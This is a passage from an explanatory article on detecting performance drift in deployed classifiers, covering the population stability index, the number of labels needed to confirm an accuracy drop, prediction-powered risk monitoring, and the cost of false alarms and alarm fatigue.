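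While they wait, many financial firms use the population stability index, which compares the old and new shares of inputs or scores in each of several bins:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share).

A common rule treats a PSI above 0.2 as a significant change. Suppose 10% of payments used to have a confidence below 0.60, and now 20% do. With two bins, PSI = 0.10 × ln 2 − 0.10 × ln(0.80/0.90) = 0.08, which is below the limit even though the share has doubled. The share would have to reach about 27% to trigger the rule. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test would easily detect the doubling in a batch of 1,000. A fixed limit of 0.2 avoids alarms about tiny changes in huge batches, but Solozobov points out that such rules have no known error rates.

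There is less published evidence than in medicine. Solozobov simulated waits of 30 to 180 days on public card data with artificial drift. The paper also describes PRODEM, a 2025 system that learned to predict monthly drops in a fraud classifier's performance from signals available without labels. PRODEM used real Mastercard data, which outsiders can't obtain, and Solozobov considers monthly results too coarse for decisions that banks make daily or weekly.

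### What a few labels can settle

After an alarm, the operator can label a random sample of recent inputs to find out whether accuracy has fallen. If p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the lower accuracy worth detecting, the number of labels needed is about

n = [1.645·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

Using 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly confirming a fall to 5%, and using 0.842 gives an 80% chance of confirming a real one. For a fall from 80% to 72%, as when customers moved from computers to phones, the operator needs [0.658 + 0.378]²/0.0064 ≈ 170 answers. The operator concludes that accuracy has fallen if fewer than about 75% of them are right.

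The formula treats the old accuracy as known. If the developers measured it on a sample about as large as the operator's, each sample needs about 350 labels. Detecting a smaller fall also takes more labels, about 650 for a fall from 80% to 76%. On Telegram, about 75 labelled messages would have given an 80% chance of confirming the fall between January and February, and a few dozen would have been enough by May.

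The labelled sample has to be random. If the operator labels only low-confidence answers, the measured accuracy will be too low, and errors made with high confidence will stay hidden. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that a tool has reported as normal without a radiologist. When errors are rare, the sample has to be large. Confirming that the error rate among "normal" answers has risen from 2% to 4% takes about 390 X-rays.

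An operator can also label a few inputs all the time instead of waiting for an alarm. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many guessed ones:

1. A second model guesses labels for a large unlabelled batch, and the monitor computes the classifier's error rate against these guesses.
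2. For a small random sample with true labels, the monitor computes the error rate twice, against the true labels and against the guesses.
3. It adds the difference between these two rates to the result of step 1.

Suppose the classifier's error rate on 1,000 unlabelled emails is 22% when measured against a second model's guesses. On 100 labelled emails, it is 20% against the guesses and 26% against the true labels. The guesses understate the error rate by 6 points on the labelled emails, so adding 6 points to the 22% gives a corrected estimate of 28%. This correction removes the bias on average, however bad the second model is. A good second model also reduces the random variation, and the method can give less weight to a poor one.

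The monitor then computes a lower limit for the average error since monitoring began. It raises an alarm if this limit exceeds the upper limit for the original error by more than a chosen tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level fixed in advance, provided the labelled inputs are a random sample of current inputs.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated changes, with one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step. When noise gradually covered a set of photographs, the true error passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the test. When a language model began to receive harder questions, its true error passed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and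 the labels-only monitor at about step 530.

The guessed labels shortened the delay by 12% to 20%, a useful but modest gain. A better second model helps more. In the language-model test, the average alarm time fell from step 509 with the weakest second model to step 450 with the strongest. These results are for a 25% limit on the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

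Averaging over the whole history also makes the method slow to detect a change in a system that has run for a long time. Suppose the error rate is 20% for 1,000 steps and then rises to 28%, and the tolerance is 5 points. The average since the start doesn't pass 25% until about 1,670 steps after the rise, even if every error is known. An operator could restart the average every few months, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. A separate test on 170 new labels avoids this problem because it ignores the old data.

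Neither approach helps if nobody can obtain the label yet. A radiologist can read a scan today, and a bank can phone a cardholder to check a payment, but the bank can't find out today whether a borrower will repay next year.

### After the alarm

The records from Mayo suggest first checking whether the classifier is receiving the right inputs in the right form, because this is quick and often explains the alarm. If the inputs are correct, the operator can look for what changed, such as a new scanner, and label a random sample to see whether the change made the classifier perform worse.

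The right response depends on the cause. Cook and colleagues ran the first tool on request until they had updated the routing rules for the renamed scans. They retired the tool that the system change had cut off because a similar one was already in use. They stopped sending images with more than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm to the crashing tool while they developed a new model. None of these three problems called for simply retraining the same model on recent data.

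If a labelled sample confirms lower accuracy, the operator can send more cases to people while looking for a remedy. Recalibration is enough if the answers are still good and only the probabilities are wrong. Retraining is necessary if the classifier has to learn a new relation between inputs and labels. Solozobov describes a common precaution for retraining, which is to run the new model beside the old one before switching. Cook and colleagues don't report measurements comparing these responses, and Luis and colleagues didn't evaluate any of them.

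False alarms use up staff time. Suppose an operator tests one batch a day at a false alarm rate of 5%, and two harmful changes happen each year, of which the monitor detects 90%. It will raise about 18 false alarms and 1.8 true ones a year, so roughly ten in eleven alarms are false. If staff label 170 inputs after each alarm, at two minutes per input, the false alarms take about 100 hours a year.

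Staff may also start to ignore the alarms, which is known as alarm fatigue. If they investigate only half of them, the effective detection rate falls from 90% to 45%. The haemorrhage monitor could cause alarm fatigue where haemorrhages are rare, because nearly four in five of its flags on negative answers would be false. Fang and colleagues warn that loose thresholds can undermine trust and efficiency, but neither they nor Luis and colleagues measured how clinicians respond to repeated false alarms.
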